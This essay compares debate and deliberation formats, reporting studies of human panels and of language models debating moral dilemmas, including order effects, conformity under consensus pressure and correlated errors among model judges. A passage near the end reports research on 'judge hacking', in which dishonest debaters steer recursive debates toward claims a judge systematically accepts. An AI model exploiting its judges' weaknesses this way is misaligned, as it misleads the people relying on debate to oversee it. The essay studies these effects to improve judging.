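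Assigned sides guarantee that a judge who has to decide the question will hear a case for each answer. If two Ethics Bowl teams both oppose kidney sales, she may never hear the best argument in favour. But an advocate assigned a side has less reason to concede anything, and what he says is not evidence of what he believes after thinking about it. NHSEB accepts a responsible change of mind as a sign that students are learning, whereas a Lincoln–Douglas debater who came to agree with her opponent during a round would lose.

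### Questions that may not be open

A format that invites students to consider every side also treats all its questions as open. In *Not Up For Debate*, Horn (2024) considers the objection that this can be immoral. Critics say that treating some topics as open to debate disrespects particular people and risks making harmful views seem normal.

One question in the final of the 2018 high school championship was whether the state may take the vote away from people convicted of serious crimes. A student whose mother had lost her vote might have to listen while classmates politely weighed whether her mother should count as a full citizen. If that is an insult, their politeness wouldn't remove it, because the objection is to asking the question at all.

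Horn argues that the values behind Ethics Bowl require its organisers to take this challenge seriously, and he concludes that running the competition ethically takes caution and skill. The rules can help: Northeastern University lets teams argue that a question is offensive because of what it assumes, and tells judges not to penalise them for challenging a case. A student can therefore make the complaint part of her answer, whereas a Lincoln–Douglas debater assigned a side she finds repugnant has to defend it or risk losing.

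The reply leaves unclear who should decide that a question is settled. In the eighteenth century, many people would have considered it settled that slavery was permissible, and opponents of slavery needed others to treat the question as open. But organisers who leave a question out of a school competition haven't forbidden anyone to discuss it elsewhere. They may reasonably think that fifteen-year-olds shouldn't have to compete for points by arguing about whether a classmate deserves equal rights.

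### Taking a position early

When participants must take a position can also affect what they conclude. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2016), in *Small Differences that Matter*, tested this in Geneva with discussions about extending foreigners' political rights. Some participants had to take a position at the outset, some did not, and some reflected first.

Opinions changed most among participants who didn't have to take a position, but these participants showed no sign of having learned anything, and the quality of their discussion was poor. Group influence was also strongest in this format. An organiser who judged formats only by changes of opinion would therefore have chosen the one in which people were most inclined to follow the group.

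The direction in which opinions change also doesn't show whether a moral discussion has worked. In *Communitarian Deliberation*, Bächtiger and Baccaro started from the intuition that deliberation would make people more sensitive to the position of residents without political rights. In two experiments with randomly selected citizens of one canton, opinions did not move in a progressive direction. A supporter of extending those rights might blame the format, while an opponent might say that the participants had thought about the issue and reached the right answer.

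### Who speaks first

Language models can also reach different moral verdicts depending on when they have to answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. These were the posts, out of 3,272, on which commenters disagreed most. The models could find the writer at fault, the writer not at fault, everyone at fault or nobody at fault, or ask for more information.

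In simultaneous debates, two models answered without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The table gives the share of all dilemmas in which a model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
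| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

When Claude and GPT disagreed, Claude changed its verdict about five times in six and GPT about one time in eleven. Someone who saw only the final verdicts would think GPT had much better arguments.

The sequential debates, in which the second model read the first one's answer before giving its own, make this hard to believe. With Claude first, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in agreement after one round, compared with about 40 per cent with GPT first. The two had agreed on only 66 per cent of dilemmas when answering independently. GPT had seldom changed its answer after reading Claude's explanations, but it often agreed with Claude when it hadn't yet answered.

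Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate the two tendencies. One earlier vote for a verdict in the same round made GPT's odds of choosing it 9.2 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 90 per cent. The odds were 5.2 times as high for Gemini and 1.03 times as high, practically no effect, for Claude.

With three models, the speaking order could change the verdict as well as how quickly the models agreed. When GPT went first and Claude third, GPT steered more than 70 per cent of dilemmas towards a verdict that the writer was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude went second.

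Models told to value agreement as much as correctness changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. Models told to concentrate on convincing their opponent changed them less often. GPT remained less flexible than the other two models when told to value agreement.

The experimenters ran each debate only once, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently. The debaters also gave the verdicts themselves, with no separate judge. Still, the results are a reason for a panel of judges to submit written verdicts before anyone speaks. If the first vote is taken aloud around the table, whoever sits nearest the chair could have a good deal of influence.

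Carro and colleagues had debaters speak simultaneously because an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers had found that judges could favour the second speaker. But debaters who speak at the same time can't answer each other until the next round. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener could make fewer mistakes if one debater replied to the other than if they spoke together. A reasonable compromise is to have both sides open and close simultaneously and take turns in between.

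### More than one judge

Adding judges can make a verdict depend less on one person's weaknesses. Most debate experiments use one judge per debate, but Carro and colleagues also tried panels in experiments with 507 human participants. Each of their factual questions had two possible answers.

| | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
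| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People in a discussion group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People in a group with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting had the best result, but most of the improvement came from hearing the debate, and voting contributed less than it appears to in the table. For both votes, the researchers regrouped the answers of people from the individual and discussion experiments instead of convening new panels. Those people had been right 61.3 per cent of the time on their own. Compared with that figure, a simple majority added about one percentage point and weighting added about four.

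Weighting votes by confidence helped because confident judges were more often right. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. On a moral question, nobody can check whether confident judges do better. Someone who has never doubted that consent settles everything will be surer than someone who has thought about how poverty affects consent, and a weighted vote would give the first person more say.

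In this experiment, discussion did not improve the human groups' accuracy after the debate. It can still be useful in a moral dispute, where members may need to find out what the others mean by "exploitation".

The results for language models were worse. The researchers instructed some model judges to start with a true belief about the general topic and others with a false one, then formed panels in which one group outnumbered the other by one. Panels of seven judges were not reliably more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Most of the drop came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93 to 82 per cent.

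Pressure to agree seems to explain part of this. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion, compared with 5 per cent of those in the majority. Without that requirement, the figures were 25 and 8 per cent. In these uniform panels, lone judges who were right also gave way somewhat more often than lone judges who were wrong.

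Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent in seven-judge panels that mixed different models, while accuracy fell slightly in panels of seven copies of one model. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it's unclear whether the models or the backgrounds explain the difference. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels.

### When judges share a weakness

The case for juries is different when debaters look for a judge's weak points. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A debater can't plan to exploit a judge's occasional random mistakes. But if the judge accepts nearly any claim in medical jargon, the debater can steer a recursive debate to such a claim.

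Adding judges to a panel won't stop a debater from misleading it if they all share the same weakness. If their weaknesses differ, the debater has to find a claim that misleads most of them at once. This is hardest when the weaknesses conflict, for example when one judge is impressed by jargon and another distrusts it. If one judge is impressed by jargon and another by confidence, the debater can use both.

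A large panel can increase the effect of rhetoric. If the 8.6-point shift from Liu and colleagues' detective stories applied to an otherwise even contest, a single judge would choose the manipulated side 58.6 per cent of the time. A majority of seven such judges, voting independently, would choose it 68 per cent of the time.

A majority vote magnifies whatever influences most of the judges. When one side has much stronger reasons, those reasons will often be the main influence, and the vote can protect the better side. For example, if manipulation lowered each judge's chance of choosing the better case from 75 to 66.4 per cent, a majority of seven judges would still choose it 82 per cent of the time. In a close dispute, however, the speaker may influence most of the judges more than the reasons do.

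Language models may be particularly bad at providing independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how correlated judges' errors are within a jury, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means all the judges err on the same items. On one set of tasks, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries made up of one Qwen3 model, and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax juries.

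If the votes of n judges have a correlation of ρ, their average carries roughly as much information as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges, and seven with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.35. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges were independent, so using models from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes.

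*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares a specialised judging model with larger language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The specialised model was confidently wrong on 83 items for which all the others had given a verdict. The middle verdict of the three larger models matched its wrong answer on 82 of them. Juries that took the middle verdict were not clearly better than the best single judge on any set of questions.

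When several judges agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key might be wrong, and researchers can recheck it for at least some items. Moral debates have no answer key, so researchers can't tell from a panel's agreement whether its members share a prejudice or have recognised a good argument.

### What a unanimous panel shows

Suppose seven judges all vote to permit a public buyer of kidneys. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, then starting from even odds, the odds that their verdict is right would be about 17 to 1. If all seven had inherited the same view, their votes would provide only as much evidence as one judge's, and the odds would be 1.5 to 1. Nobody can measure how often judges are right on moral questions, and some philosophers deny that such questions have right answers.

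Agreement among judges means more if they began with different experiences and opinions. In a debate about paying kidney donors, a panel of seven transplant surgeons would have watched patients die on the waiting list, but few of them would ever have needed money badly enough to consider selling a kidney. Organisers could include people who have been in debt, people on dialysis, and people who began on each side of the question. But the surgeons and the debtors may all find payment distasteful because their country has banned it since they were children.

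Each judge could write down a verdict and the main reason for it before any discussion. If three judges approve a regulated organ market because it will save patients' lives, and four because adults may do as they like with their bodies, they agree on the policy for different reasons and could split over an unregulated market. Whether the panel counts votes on the reasons or on the verdict can also change the outcome.

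Organisers could also have the better speaker argue for opposite sides before two similar panels, keeping the arguments as close as possible. If both panels unanimously approved the scheme, the speaker's skill would be an unlikely explanation. If each panel unanimously backed the better speaker's side, the organisers would have no reason to trust either verdict, despite the judges' agreement.
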